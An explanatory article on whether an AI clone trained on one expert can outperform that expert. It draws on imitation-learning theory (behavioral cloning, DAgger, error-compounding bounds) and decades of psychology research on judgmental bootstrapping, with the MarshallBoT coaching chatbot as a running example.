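# Can an AI model copied from one expert exceed that expert?

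## What does it mean to copy an expert, and to exceed one?

A clone is a model that reproduces what one person, the source expert, does or says. Psychologists trace the idea to Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple equations. Computer scientists call the same problem imitation learning, and usually work with recorded actions instead of clinical judgments. Language models have since brought clones into offices. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes executives, consultants and professors who let virtual stand-ins speak for them. One of them, Jeremy Allaire of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his interviews, public writing and internal messages, then opened it to more than 1,000 employees.

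Marshall Goldsmith, an executive coach who has worked with more than 200 chief executives, has compared himself with MarshallBoT, a chatbot copy of him. The company Fractal built it on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have long since replaced, and supplied it with Goldsmith's books, articles and videos. Goldsmith asked it over 650 questions and edited over 250 of its answers. In ai:sight's *Inside Marshall Goldsmith's AI legacy*, he said that 60 percent of the time the bot could answer a question in his field better than he could, and that it took about three seconds where he might take hours. In The Elevate Podcast's *Marshall Goldsmith On The Future Of Executive Coaching*, he said the bot could answer "any question better than me, pretty much".

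Goldsmith does not quite claim that the bot coaches better than he does. He told The Elevate Podcast that he designed it to share information, not to ask a client questions as a coach would. He is also the only judge of its answers, and some of its material came from elsewhere. He added insights from other business thinkers. Some 400 or 500 times, when the bot had no answer, he asked Claude or another chatbot how Marshall Goldsmith would reply and kept the parts he liked. In Awesome at Your Job's *Marshall Goldsmith Giving Away All His Knowledge through AI*, he said that the bot also draws on the internet and filters what it finds through the information it has about him. When his daughter asked it how his coaching relates to utilitarian philosophy, a subject he says he had no clue about, it produced an answer. The part about utilitarianism, whether or not it was any good, did not come from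 Goldsmith.

### Four ways to build a clone

The oldest way to copy an expert is to fit an equation to the expert's judgments. A researcher gives the expert a set of cases, each described by the same few facts, or cues, and records a judgment on each. Regression then finds the cue weights that best reproduce those judgments. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) collects studies of this kind. In one, nine nuclear medicine physicians each made 280 judgments of how likely a patient was to have significant coronary artery disease, working from profiles with five cues. An equation copying one of these physicians is fitted only to the five cues and that physician's estimates. The fitting doesn't use the angiograms that showed whether the patients were ill, or anything the physician noticed beyond the cues.

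An equation can also use the same five cues to predict the disease itself. Kaufmann and Wittmann call this an ecological model. It is not a clone, because it doesn't use any physician's opinion. They call the clone a bootstrapping model, which can be confusing because statisticians also use "bootstrapping" for a method of resampling data.

When the expert acts step by step, as in a game, a neural network usually replaces the equation. Behavioral cloning trains this network on pairs of a situation *s* and the action *a* that the expert took in it. The network learns a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximizing the sum of log π(*a*|*s*) over all the recorded pairs.

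A record of an expert's actions leaves out much of how the expert chose them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle at a crossroads. The network receives only the label "turn right", even if the expert leaned 80 percent toward right and 20 percent toward left. It can recover those proportions only from many visits to the same or similar crossroads. The label also omits the options that the expert considered and rejected, and ordinary behavioral cloning does not use the outcome of the trip. A related technique, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer the expert's goal from the actions. A program can then pursue that goal by its own means, and so may do better than the expert did.

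The two remaining methods produce a persona clone from a base model, a general language model already trained on the writing of a great many people. Fine-tuning continues that training on one person's texts or transcripts, adjusting the model's weights so that it better predicts what that person would write next. The training data leaves out the thinking that came before the finished sentences, and a book of advice rarely records what happened to the people who followed it.

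Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The builder writes an instruction that describes the person, and a search program finds passages in the person's archive that bear on the user's question and adds them alongside it (retrieval-augmented generation). The model sees only the passages the search finds and relies on the base model for everything else. MarshallBoT probably mixes the two methods. Fractal's account in ai:sight mentions "supervised fine-tuning", which normally means further training on approved answers, while the interviews describe a model that can draw on a body of Goldsmith's material.

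A persona clone can copy a person's manner more easily than their opinions. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used prompting and retrieval to clone a member of their team from ten years of private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with the clone and the real person at once and tried to tell which was which. They picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is no different from guessing, although twenty rounds could reveal only a large difference. The paper cites a set of 19 studies in which clones were built from more than 500 survey answers per person. Those clones' answers to new questions correlated at only 0.20 with the person's own. It also cites an experiment in which fine-tuning better captured a person's chat style, while retrieval did better on opinions and preferences.

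Even a close match in style can be misleading. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, a 2026 comparison, found that one model came close to the style of the authors it imitated partly by reusing their sentences and phrases. A clone that quotes its source will sound right without being able to handle a case the source never wrote about.

### What the expert's record leaves out

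All four methods learn from what the expert produced, and none of them requires information about whether it was good. That information has to come from an outcome signal, a measure of success that does not depend on the expert's opinion, such as whether the game was won or the patient recovered. Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when they lead to a better score. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that in imitation the expert demonstrates the task. A program trained by reinforcement learning instead acts for itself and receives rewards.

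The rewards don't have to be based on outcomes, however. Santana allows for a human expert who watches the program and gives it positive and negative marks. A program trained that way learns what the expert approves of, which is not always what works. Goldsmith's editing has the same limit, because it moves the bot toward answers that Goldsmith likes.

A builder can also add search, which means computing ahead through possible actions and replies before choosing. A chess program with search tries a move, works through the opponent's replies and its own next moves, and compares the resulting positions. It may then play a move that the source expert would hardly ever have considered. Any improvement a clone gains from reinforcement learning or search does not come from copying the expert.

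### Noise and systematic error

Even without such additions, a copy might do better than its source by being more consistent. The psychologist Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, predicted that a program that observes one person's choices would choose better than that person because it would be "noise free". Noise is error that varies at random when the same expert judges the same case again. Systematic error, often called bias, goes in the same direction every time.

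Suppose a clinician rates the severity of a patient's illness on a scale from 0 to 100, and six months later rates the same file again without remembering it. The ratings are 66 and 54, and the correct value is 50. If these two ratings are typical, the clinician's average for this file is 60, so the systematic error, or bias, is 10 points and the noise is 6 points either way. Kahneman said in an interview with Thought Economics that total error is bias squared plus noise squared. Here that is 10² + 6² = 136, which is also the average of the two squared errors, 16² and 4².

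A clone that answers 60 every time has a total error of 100, which is lower than the clinician's. Its answer is still 10 points too high, and more ratings from the same clinician would not bring it closer to 50. A fitted equation comes close to this ideal because it applies the same weights to every file. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* notes that such a model assumes the judge uses each piece of information with perfect consistency, which no human judge does.

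Real raters do change their minds about the same file. In *Paper to Pixels*, Beckmann, Donohoe and colleagues (2026) had 21 people score ten patient files twice. The files came from tests for neglect, a condition common after a stroke in which patients fail to notice one side of space. Overall, raters' second scores closely matched their first, but the diagnosis sometimes changed, mainly because of the tasks in which patients draw or copy figures. Only seven of the raters were experts, and the researchers deliberately included difficult files, so the study is weak evidence of how often experienced clinicians change their minds in ordinary practice.

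An equation is free of noise, as Kahneman assumed all clones are, but a clone that uses a policy may not be. A policy holds probabilities, and a program must still turn them into a choice, usually by sampling, a random draw in which likelier actions come up more often. Suppose a network has learned that a chess player, in a certain kind of position, plays move A 60 percent of the time, move B 30 percent and move C 10 percent. If the clone samples from these probabilities unchanged, its choices vary exactly as much as the player's do.

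The sampling temperature, *T*, adjusts the probabilities before the program picks a move. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the three moves have probabilities of about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and as the temperature approaches zero, the clone's probability of playing A approaches 100 percent. Low-temperature sampling therefore makes a model choose its most probable output more often than that output appears in its training data.

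If A is the best move, the clone now plays it more reliably than the player does. If A is a habitual mistake and B is the right move, the clone does worse than the player. The player chooses B three times in ten, while the clone chooses it twice in ten at a temperature of 0.5 and never at a temperature near zero. Lowering the temperature removes random mistakes but makes habitual ones more frequent, so whether it helps depends on what the expert does most often.

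### Senses of "exceed"

Goldsmith's praise of MarshallBoT mixes several kinds of superiority. The bot is faster, free to use, and available in every time zone. It also has a wider range, as the question about utilitarian philosophy shows. These advantages are real, and may be most of what a client with a problem at midnight cares about, but they are also the ones we would expect. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count speed and not needing a human at decision time among the ordinary benefits of imitation, but note that designers do not generally intend a clone to produce better solutions than its expert. For plain imitation, a mathematical proof supports that limited expectation.

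Greater consistency is not enough either, since a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy every morning is perfectly consistent. Consistency matters here only where it leads to fewer or smaller errors on the same cases. From here on, "exceed" by itself means getting better results on the source expert's own task.

Saying that a clone exceeds its expert requires a standard for judging both, and the choice of standard can decide the answer in advance. If the expert's own opinion counts as the right answer, a clone can at best match the expert. Among the studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann collected, one compared pathologists' ratings of the severity of Hodgkin's disease with the number of months the patients lived. Another compared 13 physicians' ratings of heart failure with the judgment of a single physician. A high score in the second study would show that a clone agreed with that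 physician, but not that it was right about the patients.

A panel of experts is a better standard than one colleague, but it still relies on opinions. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight expert pathologists to diagnose 792 suspicious skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5 percent of them. In 72 cases no diagnosis got five votes, so the most experienced pathologist decided. This disagreement between experts is different from inconsistency within one expert, since each of the eight might give the same answer again a year later.

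When true outcomes are available, researchers often report validity, the correlation between judgments and those outcomes. A validity of 1 means that the judgments rise and fall exactly in step with the outcomes, and 0 means no linear relation. Validity does not reflect constant errors. A clinician who rates every patient 10 points too high would have the same validity without that error, because adding a constant does not change a correlation. Validity falls when the error differs from case to case, for instance because the clinician gives one symptom too much weight.

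Coaching has no objective test like an angiogram, but it can be judged by its stated purpose. On the website where Goldsmith still offers the bot, he describes his mission as helping leaders achieve "positive, measurable, long-term change in behavior". By that standard, the bot would exceed the coach if leaders who used it changed more than comparable leaders whom Goldsmith coached himself. His figure of 60 percent comes from reading the bot's answers, so it doesn't measure whether leaders changed.

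## Why would a copy stop at its expert's level?

In behavioral cloning, a network's score is the sum of log π(*a*|*s*) over the recorded pairs, and a network scores highest when its probabilities match the expert's.

Take again the chess player who, in a certain kind of position, plays move A 60 percent of the time, move B 30 percent and move C 10 percent. A network that gives these moves the probabilities *q*(A), *q*(B) and *q*(C) earns, on average over many such positions,

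0.6 log *q*(A) + 0.3 log *q*(B) + 0.1 log *q*(C).

With natural logarithms, a network that predicts 60, 30 and 10 percent scores −0.90. One that predicts 90, 8 and 2 percent scores −1.21, because it is penalized heavily whenever the player chooses B or C. No set of probabilities scores higher than the player's own. The objective contains no term for winning, so this holds even if A is the best move and the more confident network would win more games.

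With unlimited data and enough capacity, a network trained to copy an expert learns the expert's own policy. A program that samples from this policy takes each action as often as the expert would, so it reaches the same situations equally often and collects the same reward on average. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) similarly defines the goal of imitation as coming close to the expert's performance on a reward that the learner never observes, without assuming that the expert is good.

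### Copying several experts at once

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* (Proposition 1) that, under fairly simple conditions, a model trained only to imitate several experts does no better than the best of them. All *k* experts can answer the same inputs, and the recorded answer to each input comes from an expert chosen uniformly at random. The learner has infinite data and can represent any policy, and answers are sampled from the model as trained.

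The proof is short. By the argument above, training leads to the average of the experts' probabilities:

*f*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) × [*f*₁(*y*|*x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y*|*x*)].

The expected reward on an input is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward. That sum is linear in the probabilities, so averaging the experts' probabilities also averages their expected rewards. The model's expected reward is the mean of the experts' expected rewards, so it can't be higher than the best expert's. If three experts answer correctly 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time, the model is right 70 percent of the time. With only one expert, the mean is that expert's own score.

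The equal odds matter because, if each expert answered mainly the questions he or she knew best, the record would contain better answers than any one expert could give throughout. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on that record could outperform every expert. The proposition also assumes a fixed set of inputs, which a task with several steps does not have. Suppose a task requires two correct steps, and one expert always gets only the first right while another always gets only the second right. Neither expert ever completes the task, but a model that picks one of them at random to imitate at each step completes it one time in four. Both exceptions need at least two experts. A perfect clone of one person, sampled as trained, matches that person's average score however long the task is.

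### How small errors compound

Real clones are imperfect copies, which usually leaves them below the expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced much of the problem to how a clone's actions determine what it faces next. A mistake can put the clone in a situation that the expert never got into. The record has no example of how to recover, so another mistake becomes more likely.

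*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on how much worse a clone can do than its expert. Suppose each step costs at most 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert at a rate ε, averaged over the situations the expert visits. Over *T* steps, the clone's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε.

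Suppose ε is 0.001 and the task has 100 steps. If the clone recovered immediately after every mistake, it would average 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes per run. The formula's upper limit is 100² × 0.001 = 10. The clone can reach that limit because ε is an average over the steps, so all the risk may fall on the first one. The clone would then make a mistake at that step in one run out of ten. If it never recovered, each of those runs would contain 100 mistakes, and the average over all runs would be 10. If the risk were instead spread evenly over the steps, the average would be about 5.

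Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game from the game's images by copying a human expert. The track floats in space, and extra laps from the expert did not reduce how often the controller fell off. The expert's laps were all much alike and did not show how to recover from the controller's mistakes.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects those missing recoveries. A clone first learns from the expert's demonstrations. The clone then performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. A new clone learns from the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. With one lap per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

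How much this helps depends on how easily the expert could recover from a wrong action. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the clone has error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most *uT*ε. If *u* is 2, the limit in the example falls from 10 mistakes to 0.2. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, *u* is as large as *T* and the guarantee is no better than before.

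Robotics researchers still use the method, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard way to reduce compounding errors. The method would be a lot of work for a coach, who would have to read conversations in which the bot had already made mistakes and write what he would have said next.

DAgger also cannot check whether the expert's corrections are right. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that such methods neither need nor benefit from information about how good or bad an action's results are. They train the clone only to agree with the expert, and that agreement can be worthless. For example, a clone that has driven off a cliff agrees perfectly with the driver from then on, because steering no longer has any effect.

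### When errors need not compound

The worst case is less common than the early theory suggested. Foster and colleagues analyzed whole runs instead of separate steps. They considered an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's. With high probability, the clone then falls short of the expert by at most

8*R* × log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*.

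Here *R* is the largest total reward in a run, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, *n* is the number of recorded runs and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The number of steps does not appear in the formula, although *R* grows with it if every step earns a reward. This is possible because a clone always leaves the expert's path from a situation that the expert visited, and the record covers that moment.

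An inconsistent expert is harder to copy. The gap may then shrink only with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many recorded runs instead of twice as many. Human experts are inconsistent, as seen in the neglect test ratings, so a clone of a person may need many recorded runs just to come close to that person's level.

The experiments by Foster and colleagues mostly fit their theory. Clones of a program that makes a stick figure walk, and of one that plays the Atari game BeamRider, did not fall further behind their experts as the task got longer. Clones did fall further behind in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex policy. However, all the experts were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so the researchers knew that an exact copy was possible, which nobody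 can know when the expert is human.

If the network cannot copy the expert exactly, the number of steps in the task matters again. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the trained model with the best model that the network could have represented. It proves that under any objective that adds up losses step by step, as behavioral cloning does, the ratio of the trained model's error to the best model's error can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Another way of fitting the data avoids this growth in principle, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

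A clone's errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks in which a simple clone's error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the expert's actions change smoothly with the situation and the physical system tends to settle down after a disturbance. More varied demonstrations can prevent this, as can more complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time. Chess moves and words are discrete, so clones of chess players and coaches do not face this particular problem.

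### Cues the record lacks

More data cannot make up for information that the expert used but the record omits. For example, a therapist might challenge half of her clients and reassure the other half, always judging correctly from the client's voice which one is needed. A clone trained on written transcripts has no access to the voice. If the words give no hint either, the best it can do is predict each response with 50% probability. It will then challenge and reassure as often as the therapist does, but make the wrong choice with half of the clients.

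In Ross and colleagues' second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact effects of future actions, while the clone received only features of the image. Even with DAgger, the best clone traveled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The clone was also a very simple model, so missing information may explain only part of the shortfall.

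Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, reversed the mismatch by hiding information from the people demonstrating a task but keeping it in the record the clone learned from. In one experiment, people guided a mouse to a piece of cheese through computer-generated mazes. Some saw the whole maze, and others saw only the area around the mouse. Each group supplied 20 successful runs on each of 200 levels. Over 100 levels, people who saw the whole maze averaged 28.6 steps, and the "blindfolded" players averaged 51.6 because they had to explore.

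Both clones came close to the maximum score on the levels in their training data. On new levels, the clone of the blindfolded players kept improving during training, while the clone of the sighted players got slightly worse. The blindfolded players' runs were longer and so contained more data, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison with the same number of steps for each clone, using 4,600 sighted runs and 2,000 blindfolded runs. The clone of the sighted players still did poorly on new levels.

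In a second experiment, people used a remote-controlled robot arm to insert pegs of various shapes into matching holes. The researchers covered the hole in the demonstrators' camera image or added random noise to the whole image. In the following comparison, they trained each clone on 400 demonstrations with square and star-shaped pegs, then tested it on those shapes and two new ones.

| What the demonstrators saw | Demonstrators' success | Clone: square | Clone: star | Clone: plus (new) | Clone: ellipse (new) |
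|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Strong noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Very strong noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole covered | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

People who could see the hole put the peg straight in, so their clone had little chance to learn what to do when a peg did not fit. Those who could not see it had to search for it, and searching also works for a new shape. Zisselman and colleagues support this explanation with a bound on the clone's error on new tasks, one term of which scales with √(*I*/*m*), where *I* is how much information about the particular task the demonstrator uses and *m* is the number of tasks demonstrated. Hiding information reduces *I*, but it helps only while the demonstrator can still do the task, as the results with very strong noise show.

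The tests on new shapes compared the clones only with each other, so they don't show whether any clone exceeded a human expert. The paper also refers to human experts in the plural, so it is not evidence about copying a single expert. The results do suggest that an expert's smoothest performances can be poor training material. A coach's published success stories may have the same weakness if they leave out the false starts.

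### What exceeding the expert requires

Disagreeing with the expert is not always a mistake. A standard result called the performance difference lemma, which Foster and colleagues use in their proofs, gives the exact condition under which a clone's disagreements make it better. Let *V*(*s*) be the reward that the expert would collect on average from situation *s* onward. Let *Q*(*s*,*a*) be the average reward if someone takes action *a* in that situation and the expert then takes over. The difference *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*) is the advantage of that action over the expert's usual behavior. The lemma states:

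clone's expected reward − expert's expected reward = the average, over the clone's own runs, of the sum of the advantages of its actions.

Suppose the clone plays the first few steps of a task and the expert plays the rest. Each time the clone takes over one more step, the expected total reward changes by the average advantage of the clone's action at that step. Once the clone plays every step, these changes add up to the difference between the clone's expected total reward and the expert's.

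If the chess player wins 60 percent of the time after move A, 50 percent after B and 20 percent after C, his usual mixture of moves wins 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 53 percent of the time. Relative to that average, the three moves have advantages of +7, −3 and −33 percentage points. A clone that copies his proportions has an average advantage of zero. A clone that never plays C, and plays A 65 percent of the time and B 35 percent, gains 3.5 points. One that plays A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent loses 4 points.

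A clone can therefore exceed its expert only if it acts differently and its different actions are, on balance, better. Random departures from a competent player's moves rarely meet this condition, since most alternatives to a good move are worse. Only situations the clone reaches count, so a brilliant reply in a position that never arises adds nothing. The lemma also values each move by how the expert would continue. A sacrifice that the expert could not have followed up counts as a loss at first, and the clone recovers that loss only by finding the follow-up itself.

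A perfect clone performs exactly as well as its expert only if two assumptions hold. First, the clone samples its moves from the policy as trained. If it always chose the most probable move, it would gain 7 points in this position, because the player's favorite move happens to be the best one. Second, the clone has no source of information besides the expert's record. A base model trained on other people's writing, a signal that shows which games were won, or a search through the opponent's replies could each lead the clone to a better action than the expert would have chosen.

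## Can a copy win by being more consistent than its expert?

A regression equation fitted to an expert's judgments is free of the expert's noise. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg ran the best-known test of whether this makes the equation more accurate than the expert.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed judgments that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. A profile consisted of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire. About half the patients already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis, and the rest had a clear diagnosis of neurosis. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the scores had to be read together as a pattern.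 If they were right, an equation that just adds up weighted scores should do badly.

Goldberg fitted one equation to each clinician's ratings, with a weight for each of the 11 scores. He used the diagnoses only afterward, to measure how well the clinicians and their clones had done. Of the 29 clones, 25 (86 percent) had a higher validity than their source, and the other four trailed theirs by at most 0.01. Average validity rose from 0.28 for the clinicians to 0.31 for the clones. The best clone reached 0.43, higher than any of the 29 clinicians, the best of whom reached 0.39. That clone was copied from the third-best clinician, whose own validity was 0.36.

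The clones also did better than their experts on patients they had not been fitted to. When Goldberg fitted each equation on half the patients and tested it on the other half, the clone again did better in 86 percent of the comparisons. That fell to 79 percent when he fitted the equations on only 123 patients, and to 72 percent with 86 patients.

But the average gain is small. If the two groups of patients are the same size and their ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a validity of 0.28 means sorting about 61 percent of patients correctly, and 0.31 means about 63 percent. An equation fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, or about 70 percent.

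There is also some doubt about the standard, because the diagnoses were themselves clinical opinions, though based on more information than the test. Goldberg marked only three of the seven patient samples as "uncontaminated", which presumably means that whoever made the diagnosis had not relied on the same test. Among those three, the typical clone gained 0.02 in the sample of 77 patients and 0.10 in the sample of 42, but lost 0.07 in the sample of 181.

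### Where the gain comes from

Goldberg explained his results with the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It treats both the expert's judgment and the true outcome as functions of the same cues. The expert sees the outcome only through those cues, as if through a lens. The lens model equation breaks the expert's validity, *r*, into four quantities:

*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

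- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the outcome and the best prediction that any weighted sum of the cues can make.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the predictions of the expert's own clone.
- *G* is the correlation between the clone's predictions and those of the equation that best predicts the outcome. It is high when the expert weights the cues well.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert tends to depart from the clone in the right direction, for example by recognizing a meaningful pattern in the scores.

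The clone's validity is *G* × *R*ₑ. Regression splits the outcome into a part that a weighted sum of the cues can predict and a remainder that is uncorrelated with any such sum. The clone is a weighted sum of the cues, so it can correlate with the outcome only through the predictable part. The clone's correlation with the predictable part is *G*, and the predictable part's correlation with the outcome is *R*ₑ. The lens model equation gives the same result when *R*ₛ is 1, because the term with *C* is then zero.

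The table compares Goldberg's averages for the typical clinician with those for the average rating of all 29 clinicians. It also includes the patient sample in which the clones did worst.

| | Typical clinician, 861 patients | Average of all 29, 861 patients | Typical clinician, sample of 181 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| *R*ₑ | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| *R*ₛ | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
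| *C* | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Validity of the human ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Validity of the clone | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

For the typical clinician, *G* × *R*ₑ is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.313, which matches the clone's measured validity. Multiplying by *R*ₛ lowers this to 0.241, and the term with *C* adds 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046. The total is 0.287, close to the clinician's measured 0.28, but not an exact match because the figures are rounded averages over 29 people. Replacing the clinician with the clone therefore gains 0.072 by removing departures from the clinician's usual weights, but loses 0.046 because some of those departures were right.

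Some of these departures may not be noise. A clinician who always treated a certain combination of scores as a warning sign would be perfectly consistent, but would still have an *R*ₛ below 1, because a weighted sum cannot express that rule. Goldberg could not distinguish such rules from noise because he had no repeated ratings of the same profile. The low value of *C* shows only that most of the departures, whether random or deliberate, did not improve accuracy. A low *C* seems to be common, since *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* cites an average of 0.08 from earlier research.

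In the sample of 181 patients, the clinicians' weights matched the best ones poorly, with a *G* of only 0.24. Their departures from their own weights were often right, and were more useful than the weights themselves. The equation kept the weights but left out the departures.

An equation fitted to the average rating of all 29 clinicians was no more accurate than the average itself, either. Averaging had already canceled much of the individual noise, as it can in neural networks trained on many people, and it kept the nonlinear knowledge that the clinicians shared. The average rating, at 0.35, was also better than the typical clone, at 0.31. The best clones were more accurate than the average, but Goldberg found no reliable way to identify the clinicians they were copied from without knowing the diagnoses. The clinicians whose ratings followed an equation most closely were no more accurate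 than the others.

### What the expert's weights contribute

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested whether a clone captures an expert's wisdom and discards only the lapses by comparing clones with equations that copied nobody. He and his colleague Bernard Corrigan put the cues on a common scale and chose the sign of each weight so that the cue pointed in a sensible direction. They then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times per task. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

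The table shows average validities for four tasks in which people judged individually. In two of them, psychology students predicted graduate students' first-year grades from ten facts about each student. In the last task, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and color.

| Task | People | Their clones | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
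| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The clones did better than the people in every row, but worse than equal weights. Even random weights did about as well as the clones or better, except with the ellipses. In Goldberg's data, only 5 of the 29 clinicians did better than equal weights.

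Dawes explains this by noting that quite different weights often produce similar predictions. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80. An equation can therefore do well as long as it contains the right cues and each one counts in the right direction. In Dawes's view, people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. A clone uses the cues the expert chose and combines them more reliably.

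Psychologists Yntema and Torgerson gave the six people judging ellipses an unusual advantage by training them for 11 days, showing them 180 ellipses a day and telling them the correct value after each one. This training may be why their weights were better than random ones. The formula for the value multiplied the features together, so a weighted sum could not reproduce it exactly, but the clones still did better than the people. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reports that equations built from the weights the six people said they used also reached 0.89. In this simple task, asking people for their rule worked as well as inferring it from their judgments.

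### How large the gain is elsewhere

Goldberg's result holds in many other fields, but the average gain for experts is small. Kaufmann and Wittmann compared people with their clones on 52 tasks from 35 studies, and the clones did better on 42. The average gain in validity was 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The gain was 0.12 for novices, who were mostly students, and 0.03 for experts. The interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the evidence is compatible with no gain.

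Results for experts varied by task. Clones of the nine nuclear medicine physicians scored 0.07 higher than the physicians in predicting coronary artery disease. Clones of ten clinicians who estimated patients' IQ from inkblot tests scored lower than the clinicians, by 0.17 on one task and 0.14 on another.

Kaufmann and Wittmann also report a much larger average gain, 0.23, after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. In the corrected results, which cover fewer tasks, experts gained more than novices (0.22 against 0.17), reversing the earlier pattern. The larger figure estimates what the gain would be with better measurement, but the clones in these studies didn't actually improve that much, so the smaller figure is still the better guide to what a builder can expect.

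A broader review, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), covered 259 sets of judgments from 78 papers, many of them laboratory experiments with only two or three cues. People had an average validity of 0.55, and their clones had an estimated 0.64. The clones' advantage was smaller when the judges had more expertise, could learn during the task, or had to work out the cues for themselves. The estimate for clones comes from multiplying *G* by *R*ₑ in past data, and Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only new cases can properly test a clone. Goldberg did test clones on new cases, and their average gain fell only slightly, from 0.03 to 0.02 with the smallest set of patients.

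Experts who are good at their task may also lose less accuracy to noise, which leaves a clone less to improve. The largest percentages come from students predicting grades, so they may overstate how much a clone could improve on a leading practitioner.

The way a builder codes the cues can affect whether a clone beats its expert. In a study by the accounting researcher Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 percent of the time on average and their clones 72 percent, and most officers beat their own clone. Dawes reports that Goldberg later noticed that a few extreme values distorted the ratios. After he rescaled them and fitted new equations, 72 percent of the clones beat their officers. The rescaling didn't use the officers' knowledge or the record of which companies went bankrupt, but it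 required a statistician who knew what to look for. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent of the companies correctly, better than either the officers or their clones.

In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 1,440 Americans recruited online to estimate the average high temperature in each month of the year for three cities. One city was in the United States, one elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere and one in the Southern Hemisphere. The researchers cloned each person by fitting a smooth curve to their 12 estimates for each city and using the curve in place of their answers. Half the conditions also included "model assistance", which let participants choose a large American city and see a model's temperatures for it before answering.

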